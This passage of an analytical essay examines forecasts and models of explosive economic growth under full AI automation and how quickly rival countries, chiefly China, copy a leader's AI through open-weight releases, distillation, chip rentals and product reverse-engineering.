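The typical respondent thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding the high forecasts. The American share falls under the economists' overall forecast because the rest of the world already grows faster than 2.5%. The United States reaches a majority only in the last row, which assumes that no other country gains anything from rapid AI progress.

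The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies take time to spread. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. But a survey by Karger and colleagues found that, for the long run, respondents disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy. This weakens the suggestion that economists expect slow growth only because they underestimate AI. However, the survey ended in February 2026, and only a small fraction of the invited experts took part.

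### Why these forecasts don't test full automation

Most of these forecasts don't cover the conditions that Davidson's argument starts from. The Council's eight estimates all assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, and they say their model can't produce the explosive growth that some other models find when AI automates research. A forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% in ten years may therefore be correct but no guide to what would happen once machines could build more machines without human help.

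The survey's rapid scenario comes closer to full automation, since it includes robots as well as AI researchers. However, it describes what AI can do and leaves respondents to judge how widely people will use it. It also has AI surpassing people at most tasks rather than all. In the weak-links formula, raising the automated share of inputs from 90% to 99% adds far more output than raising it from 2% to 50%, and at 100% output has no limit. An economist could therefore forecast 3.5% growth for the rapid scenario and still expect much faster growth after machines took over the remaining work.

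For AI that could do every human task, the Council cites a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45% a year. If one country grew that fast while the others grew at 3%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 90% in just under ten years.

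## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Hanson's 45% a year is one of several growth estimates for an economy in which machines do every task, including building more machines. In the models behind these estimates, growth either rises to a rate far above today's and stays there (constant-rate models) or keeps rising (accelerating models). This difference matters more for countries' shares of world output than the exact numbers do, because Davidson's argument depends on accelerating growth.

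### Growth at a high constant rate

In a fully automated economy, output depends on capital alone, because capital now includes the robots and computers that replace workers. Let q be the annual output from each unit of capital, so that output is q × K. Each year the economy invests a share s of its output, which adds s × q × K to the capital stock, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out. Dividing the net addition by K gives the growth rate:

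g = s × q − δ

Today, extra machines without extra workers produce less and less, so q falls as capital builds up. Full automation would keep q steady.

The 18% growth rate in Latham-Proença's catch-up model comes from a calculation of this kind. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh assume that two dollars of capital produce one dollar of output a year (q = 0.5) and that 10% of capital wears out annually. Households choose how much to save, which leads to long-run growth of:

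g = (q − ρ − δ)/η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 0.18

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. The economy must invest 56% of its output to grow 18% a year, since 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18. With the same machines and an investment share of 25%, it would grow by only 2.5% a year. Full automation makes very fast growth possible, but only if people forgo a lot of consumption. They would have a strong reason to do so, because each dollar invested would earn 40 cents a year after subtracting wear on the machines.

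Korinek and Suh consider one scenario that reaches full automation in 20 years and another in five. Growth speeds up sooner in the five-year scenario, but the long-run growth rate is the same in both.

The formula doesn't include the size of the economy, so being larger doesn't help a country grow faster. But a country can still gain share by investing more. If one country invested 56% of its output and the rest of the world invested 40%, that country would grow 18% a year and the rest of the world 10%. At those rates, the country's share of world output would take about 41 years to rise from 25% to 90%.

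### What American industry could do with robot workers

Latham-Proença writes that he has no credible estimate of q for an economy of robots, data centres, mines and power stations. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) uses US government data to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, defines AGI by its ability to do cognitive work but argues that it would lead to physical automation, because an AI that can do every remote job can also control a robot.

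He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950, with an error of no more than a couple of percentage points.

A small example shows how to calculate a growth rate from the tables. Suppose an economy makes only machines and electricity. A factory needs one machine and half a unit of electricity for each machine it makes in a year. A power station needs three machines for each unit of electricity it supplies in a year. Making one machine a year therefore requires 2.5 machines, one in the factory and 1.5 in the power station. If nothing wears out, 2.5 machines can produce one more each year, so the economy can grow by 40% a year, rather than the 100% we would get by counting only the factory.

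The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum rate for any number of industries. Binder applies his method to 402 American industries as they operated in 2017, replacing the workers with robots and computers but changing nothing else. He finds that output could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Output would double every 20 months if half of it were consumed.

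The American economy today consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of its investment replaces worn-out capital, because it lacks extra workers to staff new factories. Robots would supply that labor cheaply. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, doing work now paid at $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder's technical account, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, tests the result under different assumptions. In the table, "emergency hours" means that plants run much closer to full time than they do now.

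| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, present plant hours | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computers at expected cost | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computers at ten times that cost | just over 2 years |
| Expected cost, emergency hours | 0.9 years |
| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 1.2 years |
| The same, with households consuming part of output | 2.2 years |

If plants ran the same hours as they do now, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would add most of a year to the doubling time. Binder writes in the article that such a rise wouldn't significantly affect growth. Growth would still be extremely fast, but the cost of robots matters more than the article suggests.

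Korinek and Suh disagree with Binder less about what machines can do than their headline growth figures imply. If Korinek and Suh's economy reinvested everything, it would grow at 40% a year, compared with 59% in Binder's case with costlier mining and construction delays. With Korinek and Suh's assumptions about saving, Binder's economy would grow at about 27% a year and double every two and a half years, while theirs takes nearly four years to double. How much people choose to consume therefore affects growth at least as much as what the machines can do.

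Another estimate, in *The industrial explosion*, which Davidson co-wrote, also has robot factories copying themselves about once a year with current technology.

Binder is cautious in one respect, because he keeps production methods designed around human workers. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, however, he removes offices and other things that only people need, and lets industries choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner. He also brings back older methods. A steel mill from 1947 might employ fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it ties up less capital, so it becomes the better choice once workers are cheap robots. With these changes, output could double in four to eight months. He calls this estimate a "grab bag" of effects, each with its own uncertainties.

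The calculation gives similar growth rates for other rich countries. Binder had no reliable data for China but expects somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese production uses more labour and less capital. Neither result suggests that the United States would have a lasting advantage from its production methods. Differences in saving could matter much more. If two equal economies could each grow at 80% a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large as the second after two years.

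### Why the first doubling would take years

The American economy makes many consumer goods and services but relatively few of the machines and metals that a self-expanding economy needs, so it would have to change what it makes before it could double every year. Binder models this build-out in *The AI industrial explosion part 2* while keeping people's consumption at its present level.

Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Of the important industries, electricity takes the longest to grow. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is little spare capacity to redirect, and power stations need a lot of capital. The table shows how long electricity and other utilities take to grow.

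| Utilities output | Present plant hours | Emergency hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Quadrupled | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times as large | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that new plants start producing immediately. With an average construction delay of six months, emergency hours and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Production as a whole also takes several years to double. Robot output rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

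A much smaller initial investment would delay the build-out by only several years. Binder uses a simpler model in which investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate robot economy, which reinvests all of its own output. If they invest 13% of GDP a year, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. The robot economy doubles about every year, so it takes about seven years to make up for an investment 130 times smaller.

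A leader would gain most of its share after the build-out. Even if it reinvested everything, its electricity output wouldn't double within the first two years, so Binder's remark that a two-year head start means four times the production can apply only once production is doubling every year. The figures may be too pessimistic in one respect, because the economy would probably have started building more robots and power stations before full automation.

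### What physical output measures that GDP doesn't

Binder measures growth in physical output, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and numbers of machines, and does not convert it into GDP. GDP depends on prices, and an industrial boom on this scale would make manufactured goods far cheaper relative to anything only people could provide.

Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services from other people. The quantity of goods doubles every year, while the quantity of services stays the same. Real GDP would double every two years, because it weights each product's growth by its share of spending. If goods became so cheap that they took only a tenth of spending, GDP would double every ten years, even if factories still doubled their output every year.

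A country could therefore make 90% of the world's machines, ships and weapons long before it had 90% of world GDP. Military potential depends on how much a country can build, so physical output measures it better than GDP does. GDP is better for comparing the value of everything people buy, including medical care and teaching.

Physical output is also hard to measure as a single total, because tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours can't be added together without using prices. This doesn't matter when every industry grows at the same rate, as in Binder's fastest-growing economy. During the build-out, industries grow at very different rates, so he uses energy production as a rough guide to total output.

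### When growth keeps accelerating

Binder's economy grows by making more of the same machines. If AI also automates research, the machines keep getting better, and the growth rate itself may rise. Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of the economic literature that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone.

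*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops that could keep growth accelerating. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Growth accelerates if the two loops together are stronger than this effect.

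For a single technology, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a condition that, in simpler notation, becomes:

φ + λ × x > 1

φ measures how the current level of technology affects further progress, and it is negative if each advance makes the next one much harder. λ is the percentage by which progress rises when research effort rises by 1%. x is the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1%. When people do all the research, x is close to zero, because better technology doesn't quickly produce more scientists. Automation raises x, since better AI can do more research on the same chips.

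Suppose φ is −0.5 and λ is 1. If software that is 1% more efficient lets the same chips do 1% more research, x is 1 and the total is 0.5, so progress slows down. With the economic loop, the same improvement also raises output. If the extra output pays for 0.6% more chips, x rises to 1.6 and the total to 1.1, so progress accelerates. Growth that wouldn't accelerate from better software alone could therefore accelerate once the country also expanded its chip factories.

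Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI. When AI fully automated software research but only 5% of other work, the model reached a "singularity", the point at which its equations give infinite output, within six years. Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the one that gives constant 18% growth. The results differ mainly because only the simulation includes automated research.

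Nobody knows whether real economies would meet the condition. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would be enough on its own to sustain accelerating AI progress: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for making more chips. These are judgements about AI progress, which wouldn't automatically make GDP grow faster.

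*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a requirement for the software loop. If the number of chips is fixed, AI must get more research out of each chip as well as learn to do more kinds of research task, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

The time each loop takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't reach a singularity unless this time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each round takes a year and multiplies output by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. Output is 64 times as large after three years and about 1,000 times as large after four, but it is never infinite. Growth like this would still be enough for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world.

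The time it takes to build factories limits how short a round can be. Binder's third part models a simple economy with a construction delay of τ years, in which the growth rate satisfies g = a × e^(−gτ), where a is the rate without any delay. Machines ten times as productive would make output double ten times as fast if there were no delay, but with a six-month delay they would only cut the doubling time from about a year to about three months. Better technology therefore speeds up growth less and less unless it also shortens construction.

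Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a different conclusion about automated research. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live entertainment. Growth can't continue indefinitely without more bottleneck work, but it can continue while supplementary work stays fixed. After AGI, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does science, the growth rate becomes:

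g = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 2 and computing power grows by 20% a year, the economy grows by 30%. The rate is higher than without automated science, but it stays constant.

Restrepo's result depends crucially on the assumption that computing power grows at a rate set outside the model. In Davidson and colleagues' economic loop, higher output funds more research, including more chips. Restrepo leaves out this link and acknowledges that growth could explode only if computing power did too. His result also implies that if every country could use AI equally well, a country's share of world output would eventually depend on its share of the world's computing power, in which he includes the energy and machines needed for physical work.

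Davidson's two-country example needs more than the acceleration condition, because research that every country shared could speed up growth equally everywhere.

### Growth before automation is complete

An economy might grow very fast well before machines can do everything. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, simulates the transition to full automation with a model called GATE. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks. Explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, requires automating roughly 50–70% of them.

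GATE does include weak links, since its tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Its default setting corresponds to an elasticity σ of about 0.6 in Jones's argument, which allows easier substitution than the 0.2 behind his low estimate. Potlogea and Ho report that much stricter settings usually still produce a large acceleration.

They also added three frictions to answer critics:

- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less.
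- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI can't move to others, so the remaining tasks hold back production more.

With all three, the model still gives growth of 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

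The model's near-term results are plainly wrong, so its other numbers deserve less weight. It gives growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Two of the frictions reduce that to around 15%, still far above actual spending. The model leaves out the robots needed for manual work and the time businesses take to adopt AI. It also leaves out improvements in technology outside AI, which would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho present it as a guide to how the economy might behave, and conclude that neither sceptics nor believers in explosive growth have good grounds for certainty.

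### What could hold growth back

Binder accepts that some tasks may be hard to automate but thinks this would cause only a limited delay. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects machines to be doing the remaining tasks by then.

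His argument works only if displaced workers can do the remaining tasks, and a former cashier can't quickly become a specialist in chip manufacturing. But even if output could never grow more than 20-fold, national shares could change a lot. A country that started with a quarter of the world's physical output would reach 87% after growing 20-fold if its rivals' output stayed the same. If one task in four couldn't be automated, its output could grow only fourfold, and its share would reach 57%.

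Limits on energy would slow growth but not stop it. According to Binder's technical account, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. With solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, output would take closer to two years than one to double.

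Minerals are a smaller problem because mining is only about 1% of output, though its costs might rise. Copper miners, for example, now work ore that is about 0.5% copper. An economy ten times as large would push them to ore of about 0.15%, which takes more than three times as much capital per tonne of copper. Manufacturers could use aluminium instead for most electrical purposes.

Production of advanced chips may be harder to expand than production of metals. A reader of Binder's technical account argued that chip production could become the main bottleneck, because it is complex and new capacity is slow to build. Binder doubted this, since chips need only a small part of the economy's capital, but he hadn't studied the question in detail and accepted that his broad industry categories might hide a problem. He also left trade out of his calculation of the maximum growth rate, which assumes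 that the United States can make everything itself. A country that still depended on ASML for lithography machines might have to wait for them, however much steel and electricity it produced.

Regulation could delay the build-out for longer. Binder expects regulation to fail eventually, because a robot economy could grow almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would soon be much richer. Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, adds that if potential output doubled every year, rules would have to hold production further and further below potential to keep growth normal. He also argues that slow adoption would delay fast growth but not prevent it. Suppose actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year. After five years of doubling, potential output is 32 times its starting level, so even that small fraction more than doubles actual output. From then on, output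 roughly doubles every year.

These replies show that growth could be fast if governments and companies pursued it. Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, and commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. An older review, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

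People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Binder and Cunningham both argue that this wouldn't stop factories from expanding. If families still hire human babysitters and concertgoers still pay to hear human singers, those services become expensive compared with goods, and GDP grows more slowly than physical output.

It is less clear who would want so many goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy doubling every year would pass that level in under four years. It could keep growing if people found new things to want, or if companies and governments kept reinvesting to stay ahead of their competitors. Readers of Binder's technical account suggested arms races as one source of almost unlimited demand. A government trying to outgrow the rest of the world would be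 another, since it would want more factories whether or not its citizens wanted more goods.

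## How quickly rivals obtain the leader's AI and technology

Very fast growth raises a country's share of world output only while its rivals can't match it. To match it, they need AI models, the methods for making those models, the chips to run them, and the products that AI helps to invent. These spread at different speeds. A rival can download a model within a day if the developer has published it. Methods spread through research papers, employees who change jobs, spies, and the answers that models give their users. Chips take longer, because someone has to manufacture them before a rival can buy or rent them. A rival can buy a product and take it apart, but may still be unable to make a copy. Nikon and Canon, for example, couldn't match ASML's lithography machines.

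### How far Chinese models trail American ones

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind.

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. That gap isn't the same as the gap between China and the United States, but Chinese companies lead the open-weight category, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

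| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, overall | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, overall | April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
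| Open-weight and closed models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

How far rivals lag behind the leader depends on the test. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes on answers. But K3 did significantly worse than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap between the two countries at around 3%, the lowest on record. That gap in scores could represent one month of progress or ten, depending on how fast scores are rising.

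CAISI's comparison covers only models that companies have released to the public. If American companies keep their best models for their own research, China is further behind than these figures suggest.

A seven-month lag would have little effect on national shares of world output at moderate growth rates. If AI added 16 percentage points to annual growth, as in Latham-Proença's central scenario, and every other economy got the same boost seven months after the United States, the American share would rise from 25% to about 27%. If AI instead doubled output every three months for at least seven months, the same lag would raise the share to about 63%.

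Open-weight models also limit how far the rest of the world can fall behind in access to AI. A country with no AI companies of its own can run a model that trails the frontier by a few months, if it has the chips. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. A government can cut off foreign customers of a closed model, as the US government did in June 2026, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

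### Computing power and use in industry

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's $9.3 billion.

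These figures don't show either country's share of the world's AI chips. The comparison of companies leaves out larger Chinese firms such as Alibaba, and the investment figures leave out Chinese government spending, an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, so it could power many more chips if it could get them.

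China doesn't depend entirely on foreign ideas either. About 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the trend of the past decade continues, China could have twice as many researchers as the United States by 2028. Even if American companies kept all their methods secret, many researchers in China would probably rediscover some of them.

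A country can have a good model without using it productively. The Council on Foreign Relations describes AI deployment as "fairly independent" of its development. The United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, 27% weren't using AI and only 7% were using it significantly.

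Data on chatbot use and business surveys are little help in judging whether American or Chinese factories use AI more, and factory use matters most for physical output. The Chinese government is pushing for wider industrial use, and in January 2026 eight of its agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing. Earlier technologies also suggest that access and use can diverge. *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (Comin, 2016) found that poorer countries now get new technologies sooner but use them less intensively.

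### Training on the leader's answers

Chinese developers can do more with fewer chips partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train one of Alibaba's models further. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

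In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to Just Security, the three companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. That is an average of roughly 670 per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as busy customers.

The US government made a broader accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and say it significantly shortened development and reduced its cost.

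China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The two governments therefore disagree more about whether the practice is legitimate than about whether Chinese developers use it.

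The accusation is evidence that Chinese developers value American models' answers, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the exchanges improved Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers still need chips to train and run the new model.

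Better evidence is emerging as American companies make distillation harder. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but didn't, partly because of these safeguards, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, distillation had been saving at least one company a lot of time. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, predicted in April that distilled models might not keep up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But Z.AI did release another model, GLM-5.4, in November, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. One delayed release doesn't show that Chinese developers need distillation.

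### Renting chips abroad

Export controls had restricted sales of advanced American chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in overseas data centres. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 introduced licensing requirements meant to stop them from renting these chips in large amounts.

Moonshot AI usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects this gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI's delayed model could slip into 2027.

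A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind the frontier at release. With six months between releases, the lag grows to ten months before the next model appears, for an average of seven. With a year between releases, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. A chip restriction that lengthened the interval from six months to a year would therefore put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, or more if having fewer chips also made each model worse.

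These reports suggest that Chinese developers are limited by a lack of computing power and that renting it abroad had been an important way around the controls. They don't show how much the new rule will slow those developers down. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows licences and is only weeks old. The rule also doesn't stop China from making its own chips. In the Forethought essay, Davidson expects China to benefit from TSMC's innovations as it develops its own supply chain.

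### When the gap keeps growing

A follower can copy the leader and still fall further behind. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that improves both through its own research and by copying. In monthly steps, the equation is:

change in the gap = ν − a − δ × G

G is the gap in capability between the leader and the follower. ν is the leader's progress in a month, a is what the follower achieves through its own research, and δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. The gap grows whenever ν is greater than a + δ × G. A wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so if both speeds stay constant, the gap settles at:

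G = (ν − a)/δ

Let one unit of capability be the progress the leader now makes in a month, so that ν = 1. If the follower's own research adds 0.3 units a month and copying closes 10% of the gap each month, the gap settles at (1 − 0.3)/0.1 = 7 units, or seven months of the leader's progress. These values are chosen to match the average lag of Chinese models, but many other combinations would match it.

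Gan uses a similar value, with copying closing 10.6% of the gap each month. In his example, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. He derives this from estimates by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that the follower is six months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The 81% doesn't measure how much China learns from American companies.

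If the leader's progress then becomes ten times faster while a and δ stay the same, the gap grows from 7 units towards 97. The leader would make 97 units of progress in 9.7 months at the new speed, compared with about eight years at today's speed. If the leader keeps accelerating, the gap never settles at a fixed size, but with δ at 10% the follower stays no more than about ten months behind.

### Kokotajlo and Davidson on the speed of copying

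Kokotajlo argues that even a small country could outgrow the world. His argument assumes that rivals would still copy at human speed while the leader accelerates, a claim he had already made in 2019. Foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart a new product, work out how the leader made it and change their own production lines.

Kokotajlo also thinks copying could become slower than it is today. Many employees at AI companies now know valuable secrets, which they could leak or take to a competitor. Once AI systems did the research, hardly any people would hold the important knowledge, and a foreign government couldn't place a human spy among the AI systems. He expects that stopping AI systems from leaking would be easier than stopping a whole industry of people, and that a leader with better AI would be harder to hack.

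Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but he suspects they account for only a small part of how technology spreads. Sales and public announcements may matter more. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. A faster economy would also ship and adopt new products sooner, so rivals would see them sooner. Copying starts with clues, such as a finished product or a demonstration, so Davidson sees no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying.

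Kokotajlo was thinking of human engineers facing a country with superintelligent AI, while Davidson assumed that both sides would have very capable AI. Kokotajlo then conceded that if Germany, France and Brazil had their own superintelligent workforces, copying might speed up almost as much as invention, but he doubts that they would have them in time. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's AI research is running at 100 times human speed, a project six months behind hasn't yet matched the best human researchers.

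Davidson estimated that a six-month lead at that point might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He accepted that German companies relying on Chinese AI might then copy American products too slowly to catch up. But if two American AI companies were competing closely, German companies could rent the best American AI and use that instead. A single company with a monopoly would have a strong reason to forbid this.

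Some early evidence suggests that AI can speed up work that starts from clues. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, worked backwards from security fixes for the Firefox browser to the flaws they repaired. It produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each before users had received the updates, even though it trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities by six or seven months. Copying a robot would be much harder, because a rival would also have to find the materials and build the production line.

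The next table applies the equation to the dispute. The gap starts at 7 units, where a unit is still a month of progress at today's speed. The leader becomes ten times faster, and the follower's own research stays at 0.3 units a month.

| Part of the gap that copying closes each month | Gap after one year | Final gap | Final lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, because secrecy works | 110 | 485 | 49 months |
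| 10%, as before | 72 | 97 | 10 months |
| 30%, because copying speeds up threefold | 32 | 32 | 3 months |
| 100%, because copying speeds up tenfold | 10 | 10 | 1 month |

Even in the last row, the gap is larger than at the start. It would stay at 7 units only if the follower's own research also became ten times faster, which would require good AI and enough chips to run it.

Davidson also replies that rapid improvement in AI software will eventually end, allowing followers to catch up. The equation suggests this could take a while, because copying adds less and less as the gap closes. If the leader stopped improving at a gap of 97 units, a follower that copied 10% of the gap each month would take about 20 months to close nine tenths of it and 33 months to close all of it. In those 20 months, the leader's factories would double fewer than twice if they were doubling every year, but 20 times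 if they were doubling every month, in which case the follower would get equally good AI far too late.

### What blocking diffusion would require

A government that wanted to stop diffusion would have to control models, methods, chips and products together. For models, it would have to prevent American companies from publishing open-weight versions and restrict access to closed ones. Restricting access is difficult. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory alleges that Chinese companies reached American models through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and proxy services known as "transfer stations". To block these routes, AI companies would have to check their customers' customers worldwide, and some legitimate buyers would probably go elsewhere.

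To protect its methods, the leading country would have to prevent leaks and hacking and limit what companies announce about their products. But its own researchers also learn from those announcements, so secrecy could slow the leader down. In the equation, suppose secrecy halves the fraction that rivals copy each month, from 10% to 5%. If the leader's own progress falls by a tenth, the gap still widens from 7 units to 12. If progress falls by 35%, the gap stays at 7.

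Chip controls need the cooperation of countries that host data centres, and those countries lose business by enforcing them. According to The Business Times, data centre operators in Asia are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. China could also retaliate. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Nvidia relies heavily on China for critical minerals and other inputs to its chips.

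Products may be the hardest to control. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to prevent a rival from getting even one copy of a new chip, phone or robot to take apart. If companies follow the incentive to sell AI abroad, foreign factories would build many of these products themselves. He says American companies could instruct their AI systems not to help foreign customers copy American technology. This would let exports continue, but it would work only if customers couldn't get similar help from another company's AI.

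Kokotajlo's argument implies that a leader far enough ahead would need much less government effort. It could sell its products everywhere, because rivals would copy them too slowly for it to matter. The leader would mainly have to protect its best AI systems, and few people would have access to them.

### What would favour each side

The lag in months should help to settle the dispute as AI progress speeds up. If copying doesn't get faster, the lag should stay about the same or grow, and each month of lag will represent more progress. If Davidson is right, the lag should shrink. A steady seven-month lag could therefore support Kokotajlo's view, even though it might look as if China were keeping up. Epoch AI reported that open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a difference too small to support either side.

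The recent American restrictions will be another test of how much a determined government can slow diffusion. If Chinese models fall more than a year behind and stay there, the restrictions will have slowed it considerably, at least for AI models. If the models return to their usual lag within two or three releases, Chinese developers will probably have found other sources of data and chips, or improved their methods enough not to need them.

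The evidence so far is mostly about software, but the dispute depends heavily on physical products. A more informative measure would be the time between the first sale of a robot designed mainly by AI and the first production of an equally good one in a foreign factory. Kokotajlo's argument would look much stronger if the leader brought out a better robot every few months and foreign copies still took years. Davidson's would look much stronger if foreign firms used slightly older AI to produce a competitive robot before the leader's next version appeared.

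## When an early lead compounds and when it fades

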